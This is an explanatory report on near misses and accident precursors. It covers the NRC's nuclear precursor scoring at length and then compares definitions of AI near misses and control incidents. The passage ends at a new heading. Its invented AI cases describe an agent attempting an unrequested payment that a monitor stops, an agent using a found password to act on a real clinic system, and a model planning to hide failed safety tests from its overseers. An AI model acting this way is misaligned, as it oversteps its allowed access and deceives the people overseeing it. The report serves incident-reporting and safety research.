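# Near Misses and Precursor Events for Advanced AI Systems: Definition, Collection and Use in Estimating Catastrophe Risk

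## What are near misses and accident precursors?

A near miss is an event that did not cause the harm in question but could have if one or more further things had gone wrong. Airlines, reactor operators, chemical plants and hospitals collect reports of near misses so that they don't have to learn only from disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also uses its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to calculate how likely selected reactor events were to end in damage to the reactor core. Advanced AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so evidence about how one might happen, or how likely it is, has to come from events that fell short of one. The older industries have studied such events for about half a century, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

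### A stuck valve in Ohio

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio, was about six months old and running at 9% of full power. A safety system that isolates a steam generator when a steam line breaks gave a false signal. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* describes what followed. A valve closed and one steam generator lost its water supply, so less heat left the reactor's cooling circuit and the pressure in the circuit rose. A pressure relief valve opened and closed nine times, then stuck open. The operator shut the reactor down by hand, but coolant kept escaping, and within six minutes the water in the circuit had reached its boiling point. Even so, the main water-level gauge went to its maximum. About 25 minutes later the operator realised that the relief valve was open and stopped the leak by closing a block valve.

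The incident had no serious consequences. But the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) later found that the operators had also interfered with the emergency cooling pumps, apparently because the rising gauge reading led them to think the circuit had plenty of water. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, warned in an internal memo that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there trusted the same kind of gauge and cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak went on for over two hours, and much of the core was severely damaged.

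Both events were *incidents*, meaning unplanned departures from normal operation, whether or not harm follows. Only Davis-Besse was a near miss for core damage. The false signal was its *initiating event*, the first departure from normal operation in an accident sequence. The emergency pumps and the operator's closing of the block valve were *barriers*, which stop a sequence from going further. The NRC traced the stuck valve to a relay missing from its control circuit. The missing relay was a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm, even before anything happened on September 24. A *precursor* is any event or condition that forms part of a known path to an accident. The stuck valve is a precursor, and so is the missing relay once someone knows it can lead to an accident.

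Engineers draw such paths as an *event tree*, a diagram that starts from an initiating event and branches at each barrier according to whether it works or fails. The NRC's tree for Davis-Besse starts with the false signal. It then branches on whether the reactor shuts down, backup feedwater is available, the relief valve opens, the relief valve closes again, emergency water is available and the operator closes the block valve. Each path ends with or without potential severe core damage. With a probability on every branch, the chance of any one path is a product:

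P(path) = P(initiating event) × P(first branch goes that way) × P(next branch goes that way, given the ones before it) × …

After a real event, some of these factors are known. The valve did stick, so its factor becomes 1, and the product of the remaining factors is the probability that the event would have gone on to damage the core.

The NRC's analysts drew a second tree for the same event, starting from a small loss of coolant. The stuck valve is a failed barrier in the first tree and the initiating event in the second. These labels depend on where the analyst starts the tree, so two people can use them differently even when they agree on all the facts.

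### How near is near?

Definitions of a near miss differ mainly in how much more had to go wrong for an accident to occur. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), written for a workshop on accident precursors, describes a near miss as an almost complete progression that needed one other event to become an accident. By this definition, a near miss is a particularly severe precursor, and the note discourages using the two terms interchangeably. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), in a study for the US Defense Department, instead define a near miss as an event that could have had serious consequences but had few or none, regardless of how many more steps an accident would have required.

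Counting the steps between an event and disaster is a crude measure, since one very unlikely step can make disaster less likely than three likely steps do. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, looks at what kept the event from getting worse. Either an aggravating factor happened to be absent, or a barrier worked, or both. A driver who runs a red light at a busy junction and hits nobody has had a near miss because another car was so likely to be there. When a steam pipe broke at the Millstone nuclear plant in the mid-1990s, it injured no one because the workers were at lunch, which is not a reliable barrier.

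Luck and installed equipment both protected Davis-Besse. The reactor happened to be at low power, and engineers had installed a block valve, although an operator took some 20 minutes or more to think of using it. A good outcome deserves much less confidence when it came from luck than when it came from installed equipment.

### Does a bad organisation count as a precursor?

People who study accidents also disagree about how far removed from an accident a precursor can be. At the National Academy of Engineering's workshop in Washington in July 2003, specialists from aerospace, aviation, chemicals, health care and nuclear power defined the term in several ways. Some counted only the events that lead directly up to an accident. Others added changes in an organisation and its culture, and some added large events outside the organisation.

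The organisers asked everyone to use the narrow meaning of precursors, which is events in the accident chain. They wanted people to be able to discuss how an organisation might look for precursors without having to treat the organisation itself as a precursor.

However, the committee's own summary, the National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), calls the committee's definition "broad". It covers conditions as well as events, and it includes earthquakes and hurricanes. The two texts differ less than their labels suggest, because an earthquake that starts an accident is an event in the chain. The committee still excluded culture, which it treated as a general underlying condition that may make accidents more likely without being part of any specific accident scenario.

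Corcoran's chapter in the same volume uses the wide meaning. It lists 18 precursors to the serious corrosion that inspectors found in 2002 at Davis-Besse, the same plant. These include leaking joints, boric acid deposits and clogged filters, as well as truncated inspections, a falsified audit and poor oversight by the regulator.

There is a good case for including organisational problems as precursors. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, cameras had recorded foam breaking off and striking the craft on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. The accident investigators concluded that NASA's engineers and managers had come to see the foam as inevitable and the risk as acceptable. A log of foam strikes would not have recorded this change in attitude, and because of the change, NASA would not have treated the log as a warning. A failing organisation can also weaken several barriers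 at once, which an event tree will not account for if it assumes the barriers fail independently.

Poor oversight has no specific date and cannot be placed on a branch of an event tree. Most organisations have some of it, but nobody can say how many instances occurred last year or how likely each was to lead to an accident. The narrow meaning is therefore the workable one for anyone who wants to quantify events, and using it loses little as long as investigators also ask why the barriers were weak.

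Programmes also differ in how severe an event must be to count. The NRC calls an event a precursor only if it exceeds a set level of severity, while the US Veterans Administration's hospital reporting system accepts any safety-related event and even ideas for improvements. *Flirting with Disaster*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that a high threshold misses dangerous events that nobody anticipated, while a low one overwhelms analysts with trivial reports.

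### Why collect events in which nobody was hurt?

The simplest reason to study near misses is that they are more common than accidents. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, points out that accidents in aviation and nuclear power are too rare to yield much data and too damaging to allow learning by trial and error. Corcoran suggests, from anecdotal experience, that events become roughly ten times as common with each step down in severity, from accident to near miss to minor infraction. The ratio surely varies between industries.

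Near misses are also often easier to investigate than accidents. The system is usually intact and people are more willing to talk, whereas a crash or an explosion may destroy the equipment, kill witnesses and lead to litigation. Investigators can see which barriers failed and which held, and they can do so before a similar event kills someone.

An accident sometimes follows soon after a similar near miss. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made a similar mistake in similar conditions and hit the same mountain, killing everyone on board. The TWA crew had never heard of the first event because airlines had no channel for sharing such warnings. The confidential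 reporting system that US aviation uses today grew out of that crash.

Stories like this one are perhaps too persuasive. Investigators who know how an accident happened will find earlier events that resemble it, and no one tells stories about the near misses that no accident followed. The National Academy of Engineering's committee believed that the benefits of precursor programmes often justify their costs, but it knew of no comprehensive study that had compared the two. The committee also noted that a near miss is equally evidence that an accident can start and that something stopped it, an ambiguity that no amount of data removes.

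### Learning what to fix, and estimating how likely the disaster is

Organisations use near misses to learn what to repair, redesign or teach, and to estimate how likely a disaster is. An event that is very useful for one purpose can be useless for the other.

People can start learning from a single event if somebody understands it. US aviation analysts noticed reports from skilled pilots who had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s while following at the prescribed distance. A few such reports are enough to show that the prescribed distance may be too short. The analysis did not reach the right officials, and regulators acted only after several accidents. The reports are of little use for estimating how often pilots almost lose control this way, because pilots choose whether to file them. Reports to the system that collected them rose tenfold between 1983 and 1991,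 according to Issues in Science and Technology, while accident rates stayed roughly constant.

By contrast, when a train passes a red signal, equipment records it automatically. Because every case is counted, a rise in the count is a fair sign that the railway has become less safe. But engineers may learn nothing from the five-hundredth case that they didn't already know after the tenth.

Estimating accident risk from near misses requires a good count of the events, the exposure (the number of flights, hours or reactor-years in which they could have happened), and a model of what else would have had to happen for an accident to follow. Analysts can then use real events to correct the model. Suppose an event tree gives each of two barriers a 1 in 100 chance of failing and treats the failures as independent. Both barriers should then fail together once in every 10,000 times they are needed.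 If the recorded rate is once in 500, the barriers share some weakness and the model has understated the risk twentyfold.

Both purposes failed at Three Mile Island, in separate ways. According to the committee's 2004 summary, news of the Davis-Besse event never left the plant. But Three Mile Island's owner searched its files and found that a nine-line summary had reached the training department at Three Mile Island, which reviewed it and saw no need for action (Metropolitan Edison, 1979). A fuller NRC account discussed the event under valve malfunctions and omitted the operators' interference with the pumps, the detail that later mattered most. The company had an obvious interest in blaming the quality of the reports, but the President's Commission also found that the NRC had no systematic way of evaluating what plants reported.

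A 1974 federal study, known as WASH-1400, had also analysed small leaks of this kind. The President's Commission noted that, by the study's figures, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run. The NRC had not systematically used the study.

### What reactor engineers have and AI researchers lack

Reactor engineers agree that they are trying to prevent core damage. Every path in an event tree, as defined in the NRC's *Event tree*, ends in either safe recovery or core damage. Engineers built the first models of the plants before Three Mile Island, so the lack of a past disaster does not by itself rule the method out. The models also do not have to be complete. WASH-1400 had not considered the type of safety system that set off the Davis-Besse event, but the NRC's analysts could add the missing branches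 afterwards because they understood how a stuck valve leads to an uncovered core.

Even with those advantages, agreeing on terms took decades. In 2013, the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* was still clarifying whether "internal events" at a plant include fires and floods inside it.

No AI catastrophe has occurred, and researchers have not agreed on which catastrophic outcome to model, what event would start the sequence leading to it, or which barriers lie between the two. The National Academy of Engineering's committee, writing about technology in general, warned that it may be impossible to define reportable precursors precisely for new technologies, or for any system without a quantitative risk analysis. The warning applies to advanced AI, which is new and has no such analysis.

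The Babcock & Wilcox engineer could name the one change, full power instead of 9%, that would probably have uncovered the core. But if an AI system breaks into a computer network it was never meant to reach and does no damage, competent analysts may disagree about what else would have had to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, and even about whether such a break-in is part of a path to one. A precursor has to be part of a known path, so they cannot agree on whether the break-in is a precursor until they settle the second question.

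## How does the nuclear precursor programme score an event?

To score an event, NRC analysts take a risk model of the plant, mark as failed whatever actually failed, and calculate how likely the remaining defences were to fail as well. The proposal to do this came a few months before the Three Mile Island accident, from the Lewis Committee, a panel the NRC had asked to review WASH-1400, the federal study of reactor risk. WASH-1400 had estimated the probabilities of hypothetical accidents. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the panel recommended in 1978 that "potentially significant sequences and precursors, as they appear" should get the same kind of analysis, which would extend it to accidents that had begun and then stopped.

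After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) programme that summer. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) calls the timing unfortunate. People urgently wanted to know how close other plants had come to core damage, so the analysts ranked events by closeness and paid little attention to how often each kind happened.

In the programme's first major report, published in June 1982, analysts identified 169 precursors in about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. Their models were crude, because all plants of the same basic reactor design shared one set of event trees. These trees started from a loss of the main water supply to the steam generators, a loss of power from the grid, a small coolant leak or a broken steam line. The analysts drew new trees for events that didn't fit. They didn't switch to models of individual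 plants until they analysed the events of 1994.

### From a report to a potential precursor

Most cases start with a licensee event report. Federal regulations require the company that runs a reactor to file one whenever the plant breaches the terms of its licence or a safety function fails or degrades. Findings by NRC inspectors are the other main source.

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory read the reports and keep any in which the reactor shut down with complications, a safety system stopped working, or something happened that can start a path to core damage, such as a coolant leak. They also keep events that the company's own calculation puts above the NRC's threshold, and can keep any others that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. They screen out the other reports, about 85% of the total.

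An NRC analyst then reviews the rest, often with a rough worst-case calculation, and rules out many of them too. In November 2023, staff at the Dresden plant in Illinois found air in the pipework of an emergency cooling system and restored the system 38 minutes later. A contractor determined that the system would have worked despite the air, so the analyst closed the case.

Inspectors grade the shortcomings they find by colour. Green means a shortcoming raised the probability of core damage by less than 1 in a million, and red means it raised it by 1 in 10,000 or more, with white and yellow in between. If an inspector's finding covers everything that was wrong at the time, the ASP analyst adopts the colour as the score. But inspectors grade the company's failings one at a time, so the analyst has to do a separate calculation if the reactor tripped (shut down suddenly), if several things were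 out of order at once, or if nobody was to blame.

The separate calculation does not depend on whether the company was to blame. When an emergency diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, the NRC first held the company responsible, then decided it could not directly tie the company's mistakes to the failure. The analysts still scored the failure at 1 in 100,000 for one reactor and half that for the other (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

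### What failed stays failed

Each plant's risk model consists of event trees, like the one for Davis-Besse in 1977, and *fault trees*, which break each barrier down into the parts and human actions it needs. The analyst sets the failure probability of each part or action that failed to 1, or to something lower if a part was only degraded. If an initiating event happened, its probability also becomes 1. Everything else keeps its normal failure probability, including equipment that worked during the event.

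The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008) calls this a "failure memory" approach. A pump that started once might not start the next time, so the analyst gives it no credit for having started. The analyst also may not make the event worse than it was. If pump A failed, the official score is for losing pump A, even if losing pump B would have been more dangerous. These rules leave much less room for argument, because the model already contains the other things that could have gone wrong, each with a probability, and nobody has to decide which ones to consider.

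The estimate most open to dispute is the probability that the operators would have repaired or worked around a failure in time. The NRC acknowledged in 2008 that analysts and the plants' operations and maintenance staff had "genuine differences in opinion" about it. To make the estimates more consistent, analysts rate the conditions affecting the operators' performance on a three-page worksheet.

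A second analyst and a branch chief check every evaluation. If the event scores above the threshold, the company gets 30 days to comment. Before 2024, the NRC asked for comments only on events that scored at least 1 in 10,000. A company may argue, for example, that it had another pump that could have cooled the core. The NRC accepts this only with evidence that the pump was already there, that written procedures covered its use, that the operators had trained on it, and that they would have had enough time to use it. The NRC then publishes the final analysis and enters the score in a database that ranks every precursor since 1969.

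### Two scores and their thresholds

If an initiating event occurred, the score is the *conditional core damage probability* (CCDP), the probability that the event would have ended in core damage, given what had already failed. If a fault was present but nothing started, the score is the *increase in core damage probability* (ΔCDP), the extra probability of core damage that the fault added while it lasted:

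ΔCDP = P(core damage during the period, with the fault) − P(core damage during the period, without it)

When a reactor trips while something is also out of order, the analyst calculates both and reports the higher.

An event is a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and a *significant precursor* if it scores at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page adds a middle category, the *important precursor*, at 1 in 10,000. According to the NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, an event at that level generally carries more risk than the annual risk estimated in most plants' own studies. The NRC includes significant precursors in its annual reports to Congress, and its target is to have none.

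The lowest threshold is partly a matter of convenience. The analysts first applied it to the events of 1987, and 30 of that year's 63 events fell below it. To keep routine shutdowns out of the count, the NRC uses a higher threshold for initiating events at some plants. If a plant's CCDP after permanently losing its normal means of removing heat would be above 1 in a million, that CCDP becomes the plant's threshold. In March 2024 a transformer caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana and the reactor tripped. The event scored 6 in a million, but Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, so it was not a precursor. Four months later, a loss of power at South Texas counted as a precursor with a score of 4 in a million.

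### A worked example with a diesel generator

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the pumps that carry the heat away need electricity. As an example with illustrative numbers, suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators in case the grid fails. Each has a 0.03 chance of failing when needed. The chance that both fail is 0.001, slightly more than 0.03 × 0.03 because the same fault could affect both. If both fail, there is a 0.1 chance that nobody restores power before the core is damaged.

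One day the grid fails. Both diesels start and nothing else goes wrong. The loss of power happened, so its probability is 1, but the diesels get no credit for having worked:

CCDP = 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

This is 1 in 10,000, an important precursor. Now suppose that one diesel was already out of service when the grid failed. Its failure probability becomes 1, and only the other diesel stands between the plant and a complete loss of power:

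CCDP = 1 × 1 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003

The score is 30 times higher, and the event is a significant precursor, even though the second diesel worked.

Finally, suppose that the same diesel is out of service for 30 days and the grid never fails. Thirty days is 0.082 years, and the plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year on average. The missing diesel raises the probability of core damage, if the power does fail, from 0.0001 to 0.003, a difference of 0.0029:

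ΔCDP = 0.082 × 0.03 × 0.0029 ≈ 0.000007

That is 7 in a million, which still makes the event a precursor, but an ordinary one. The diesel and its fault are the same in both cases, yet the score is about 400 times higher if the grid happens to fail during those 30 days. Both scores are correct, because the CCDP takes the loss of power as given, while the ΔCDP includes how unlikely it was. But some of the events near the top of a ranked list of precursors are there because of bad luck, and other companies may have been running plants with the same fault.

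Real scores for losses of power cover a similarly wide range. The South Texas event, in which the diesels started, scored 0.000004. When the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania lost grid power in July 1978 and one of its two diesels failed, the score was 0.006. The NRC found that a loss of grid power without complications is not usually an important precursor. Three losses of grid power between 2010 and 2012 were important precursors, and each came with another failure or with backup equipment out for testing or maintenance. At North Anna in Virginia, for example, an earthquake cut grid power to both reactors while one reactor's backup feedwater pump was out for testing, and a diesel at the other reactor failed. The reactor whose pump was out scored 0.0003.

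A ΔCDP also depends heavily on how long the fault lasted. In December 2023, electronic noise disabled the high-pressure emergency cooling system of a reactor at the Hatch plant in Georgia for about four hours, and the analyst dismissed the event. Three months later, the same type of system was out of order for 92 days at Browns Ferry in Alabama, and that event counted as a precursor.

However, analysts count at most one year of a fault's duration. In the example, a diesel would score about 0.00009 whether it was out of service for one year or ten. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists 90 precursors from 2009 to 2018 in which a fault was present but no initiating event occurred. Of those faults, 26% had existed for at least ten years, so their scores leave out most of the risk they posed.

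### Davis-Besse, 2002

The most recent significant precursor, which the NRC dates to February 27, 2002, occurred at Davis-Besse, the plant where the relief valve stuck in 1977. The control rods enter the reactor vessel through nozzles in its lid. Some of the nozzles had cracked and were leaking, and the lid itself had deteriorated. The lid holds in the high-pressure cooling water, so if it or a nozzle had failed, the reactor would have started to lose that water.

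Emergency pumps would then have had to replace the water, first from a tank and later by recirculating what had collected in a sump at the bottom of the building. Investigators found that debris could have clogged the sump's screens and that the high-pressure pumps might have broken down while recirculating the water. There might also have been no way to stop the boron in the water from crystallising. These problems were discovered on different dates, but the analysts scored them together because they had existed at the same time. The ΔCDP was 0.006, or about 1 in 170.

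Scoring the problems at Davis-Besse separately would have missed most of the danger. A blocked sump does little harm unless the reactor is losing coolant, and a leak is much less dangerous when the emergency pumps work. The plant had both a higher chance of a leak and a higher chance that its defences would fail, and these probabilities multiply.

### The record since 1969

| Period | Precursors | Significant precursors |
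|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 169 | 41 |
| 1988–1997 | about 200 | 3 |
| 2009–2018 | 138 | 0 |
| 2015–2024 | 74 | 0 |

The last two periods in the table overlap. Among the years it leaves out, the 1980s had 12 significant precursors, all before 1987, and the 2000s had only one, Davis-Besse. The total of 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 is the lowest for any ten-year period in the programme's history.

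In 2024, companies filed 165 event reports. Screening removed 141 of them, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. An inspection identified a tenth at Waterford, where a diesel generator had failed a test and the company had filed no event report. Six of the ten involved faults in emergency diesels or their ventilation. One diesel at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania accounts for two of the six, because the NRC counts an event once for each reactor it affects. There has been no significant precursor since, at least up to September 2025. One would have qualified as an "abnormal occurrence", and the NRC told Congress that no event at a commercial nuclear plant did so in fiscal year 2025.

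Experts disagree about how much the decline shows about safety. Sattison considers it inappropriate to judge overall trends in risk from the programme's reports, because the NRC changed its selection rules and models so often. The NRC concludes that safety has improved significantly, but says that precursor data should be only one input. It adds that the simplified calculations analysts used until 1992 may have exaggerated some scores, and that the early screening rules discarded failures that would count as precursors today.

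Even so, significant precursors have become far less frequent. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, American plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years and had 36 significant precursors, or one every 11 reactor-years. In the 1990s, a fleet of more than 100 reactors had three in over 1,000 reactor-years. Better models probably explain some of this thirtyfold fall, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it. Smaller changes from one year to the next are much less informative. Hunter found no statistically significant trend in all precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of the 74 account for about 65% of their combined risk.

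The highest-scoring event on the list, at 0.4, is a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry that an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. It disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, which closely resembled the start of the Three Mile Island accident, scored 0.001, just enough to be significant. Of the events before Three Mile Island, 29 scored higher. One was also at Davis-Besse, where a test less than three months after the stuck valve showed that neither emergency feedwater pump was working properly.

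So even if someone had calculated the scores in time, they would not have singled out the event that best foreshadowed the accident. The events with the highest CCDPs are those in which the fewest defences remained. But the likelihood of an accident also depends on how often such events happen, and relief valves stuck open repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s. Sattison argues that a good programme would rank types of precursor both by risk and by frequency, because each ranking exposes different weaknesses.

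### What the method depends on

The scores are comparable because each is the probability of the same agreed end state, core damage. In 1981, a build-up of oyster shells in a heat exchanger contributed to a loss of cooling at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. That event scored 0.007, and the NRC can rank it against a hurricane or a fire started by a candle.

The method also needs a model that includes the event. In 1990, the analysts scored 28 precursors and set aside another 53 events as potentially significant but impractical to analyse, or too poorly documented. They set aside 19 events from 1993, 12 from 1994 and none from 1997. Most of this fall came before the plant-specific models, which the analysts first used for the events of 1994, but those models may have contributed to the rest. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all the models only in December 2017, and most still leave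 out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to estimate those risks by other means.

Each branch of the model needs a failure probability, and most of these come from counting failures. A figure like the 0.03 for a diesel requires a record of how many attempts were made to start diesels and how many failed. Companies test their emergency equipment regularly, so the data build up even without emergencies. The NRC combines event reports with an industry database of equipment failures and updates its reliability studies every year. It also keeps data for 42 kinds of component on how often a shared cause disables several parts at once.

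Finally, the analysts have to hear about the events. Sattison thinks the nuclear industry was uniquely placed to start such a programme because the law already required companies to report. The NRC permanently stations inspectors at every plant, and the penalties for not reporting can be severe, so he considers compliance "virtually absolute". But companies only have to report what the rules cover. They usually don't have to report the failure of one of several redundant pumps, so analysts may miss that it was out of order at the same time as something else.

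The programme also leaves out security events, in which someone was trying to get past the barriers. Its failure probabilities describe equipment failures and human mistakes. An AI version of the method could not always exclude deliberate attempts to get past the barriers.

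## What should count as a near miss for an advanced AI system?

Before analysts can score AI events, they need a rule for choosing which ones to score. Federal regulations specify what US reactor operators must report, and the NRC finds most of its precursors in those reports. No comparable list exists for AI. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that the OECD found that regulations and databases differ on whether near misses count as AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still treats the boundary between near misses and incidents as an open problem.

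Most definitions of a near miss depend on whether the event could have led to harm. In US federal guidance of October 2026, the criterion is instead whether an agent got past its operator's controls. Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed counting any event that undermines a developer's argument that its model is safe.

Three invented events show how much the choice of definition matters. In the *blocked payment*, a company's purchasing agent tries to send $40,000 to a supplier that nobody asked it to pay, and an automated monitor stops the transfer. In the *clinic bookings*, an agent told to practise on a copy of a clinic's booking system finds the password for the real one and creates 12 appointments there. The appointments happen to fall on a public holiday, so no patient loses a slot. In the *dropped plan*, a model writes in its reasoning that it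 will leave two failed safety tests out of a report to the staff who oversee it. It then reports both, and nobody knows why it didn't follow its plan.

### Harm that almost happened

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) recognises near harm when an AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but something outside the system prevented it. A built-in safeguard that works as designed usually doesn't qualify. For example, if a robot moves dangerously, the incident counts as near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

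By this rule, the clinic bookings are probably near harm, because the holiday had nothing to do with the agent, and the blocked payment probably isn't. But the guide counts a case as near harm when a bank employee stops a victim from paying a voice-cloning scammer, so the agent's payment would presumably have counted if a bank clerk had caught it instead of the company's monitor. The guide also defines an AI system broadly enough to include its operators and workflows, so what falls outside the system is open to argument. The dropped plan is at most an "issue", the database's term for a harm that has yet to occur, because the editors normally exclude errors that stay inside testing.

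*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, distinguishes incidents from hazards by whether harm occurred. An AI incident leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" one of these, which includes near misses. The blocked payment and the clinic bookings are both hazards, and so is the dropped plan if hiding those two tests could plausibly have led to harm. An unmonitored agent with access to a company's bank account is also a hazard, even before it does anything. At Davis-Besse in 1977, the missing relay and the stuck valve would both have counted as hazards, so the category does not distinguish a weakness from the event it causes.

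*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes weaknesses, which it calls issues, from events, which it calls incidents. An issue is a hazard when it is a condition of the system, and becomes a "situation" once the system interacts with the outside world. An incident is either a near miss, which could have caused harm, or a harm event, which did. By these definitions, the blocked payment and the clinic bookings are near misses, while the dropped plan looks more like an issue.

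Wei and Heim say that their definition is not ready for practical use, and the problem is mostly the phrase "could have". *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies an engineering method of hazard analysis to AI, defines a near miss even more loosely, as an unplanned event that could have caused a loss "under different conditions or in a different environment". That covers almost any unplanned event, because the definition doesn't limit how different the conditions or environment can be.

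People also struggle to apply these tests to real cases. An older coding of 100 cases in the AI Incident Database lists 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown. But if AI resembles medicine, counting only cases of actual harm would exclude most of the evidence. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm.

### Control lost, no harm done

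*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) is voluntary guidance from three US agencies: the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI. The guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that undermine its operator's rules and safeguards for keeping it within its task and under human oversight. A *control near-miss* is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

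An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An attacker can direct an agent through *prompt injection*, by planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, or through a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour trained into the model that a particular signal sets off. The agencies treat what the agent then does as instructed, so they don't regard it as the primary cause of a control incident.

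Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, defends this exclusion. An attack and an agent's own overreach can produce similar headlines, but only an attack involves somebody trying to make the system misbehave. The remedies also differ. An operator can respond to planted instructions by screening what the agent reads, but screening does nothing about an agent that oversteps unprompted.

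Excluding events caused by planted instructions creates two problems. Investigators may need weeks to find out whether an agent read such instructions, and they can't classify the event until then. The exclusion also leaves out events that are needed to measure how often only the monitor protects the company's money. If a forged invoice had told the purchasing agent to send the $40,000, the same monitor would have stopped the same transfer, but the event would probably no longer count as a control near-miss.

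A control incident does not require harm to anyone outside the organisation, and it can happen during development, testing or use. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Such an organisation has to respond when its controls fail, without waiting for damage. The agencies also separate control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's network causes both kinds of incident.

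The clinic bookings are therefore a control incident if 12 appointments count as "significant", which the agencies don't define. The blocked payment is most naturally a control near-miss, because the agencies' example of a control incident is carrying out an unauthorised transaction, and this agent only tried to. A strict reader could object that the attempt itself broke the company's policy. Hiding failed tests would have weakened human oversight, so the dropped plan is a control near-miss if the model was reasonably likely to carry it out, but nobody knows whether it was.

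The control test leaves out disasters in which an AI system does what someone tells it to do. If a criminal directs an agent to shut down a hospital's network and the agent nearly succeeds, many people would call that a near miss, but it isn't a control near miss.

### A weakened safety argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, with evidence for each claim. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a safety case about national security before they release a frontier model. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in the safety case. In his example, a developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help a technically skilled person without cyber expertise carry out a certain attack on critical infrastructure. After release, the developer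 discovers that the model is coaching someone through that attack on an electricity substation. The discovery is an incident even if the attack fails.

Ortega objects that the people on duty may be unable to apply the OECD's "could plausibly lead to" criterion. For example, a developer might learn that someone will use its model to flood a water treatment plant's computers with traffic, but have nobody on its response team who knows what that would do to the water supply. A developer with a safety case has done much of this thinking in advance.

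An event weakens a claim if the event is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. Suppose a developer claims that its agent attempts an unauthorised payment in fewer than one in a million runs, and an attempt occurs within the first 10,000 runs. If the claim were true, the chance of that would be below 1%, so the attempt is strong evidence against the claim. A single attempt in 10 million runs would be no evidence against it. Whether an event weakens a claim therefore depends on the number of runs, called the exposure, as well as on the event itself.

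The blocked payment also weakens the claim that the agent keeps to its instructions, while slightly strengthening the claim that the monitor catches unauthorised payments. Whether it is an incident depends on which of these claims the developer included in its safety case. Ortega acknowledges that this gives developers a reason to make as few claims as possible. He suggests that a government agency could review the safety cases and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But deciding whether an event weakens such a broad claim takes much the same judgement as deciding what the event could plausibly lead to. Developers with different safety cases would also report different events, which would make their counts hard to compare.

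The proposal covers only national security threats from models already released to the public, and it does not specify how strong the evidence against a claim must be. Still, it handles the dropped plan better than the other definitions do. If the developer had claimed that its model does not plan to deceive its overseers, the plan would be evidence against that claim even though the model never acted on it.

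| Definition | Blocked payment | Clinic bookings | Dropped plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atherton and McGregor (AI Incident Database) | Usually excluded | Probably near harm | Issue at most |
| Perset and Aranda (OECD) | Hazard | Hazard | Hazard, if harm could plausibly follow |
| Wei and Heim | Near miss | Near miss | Probably an issue |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Control near-miss | Control incident, if significant | Disputable |
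| Ortega | Depends on the claims | Depends on the claims | Incident, if the developer claimed the model would not plan this |

### Near to which harm?

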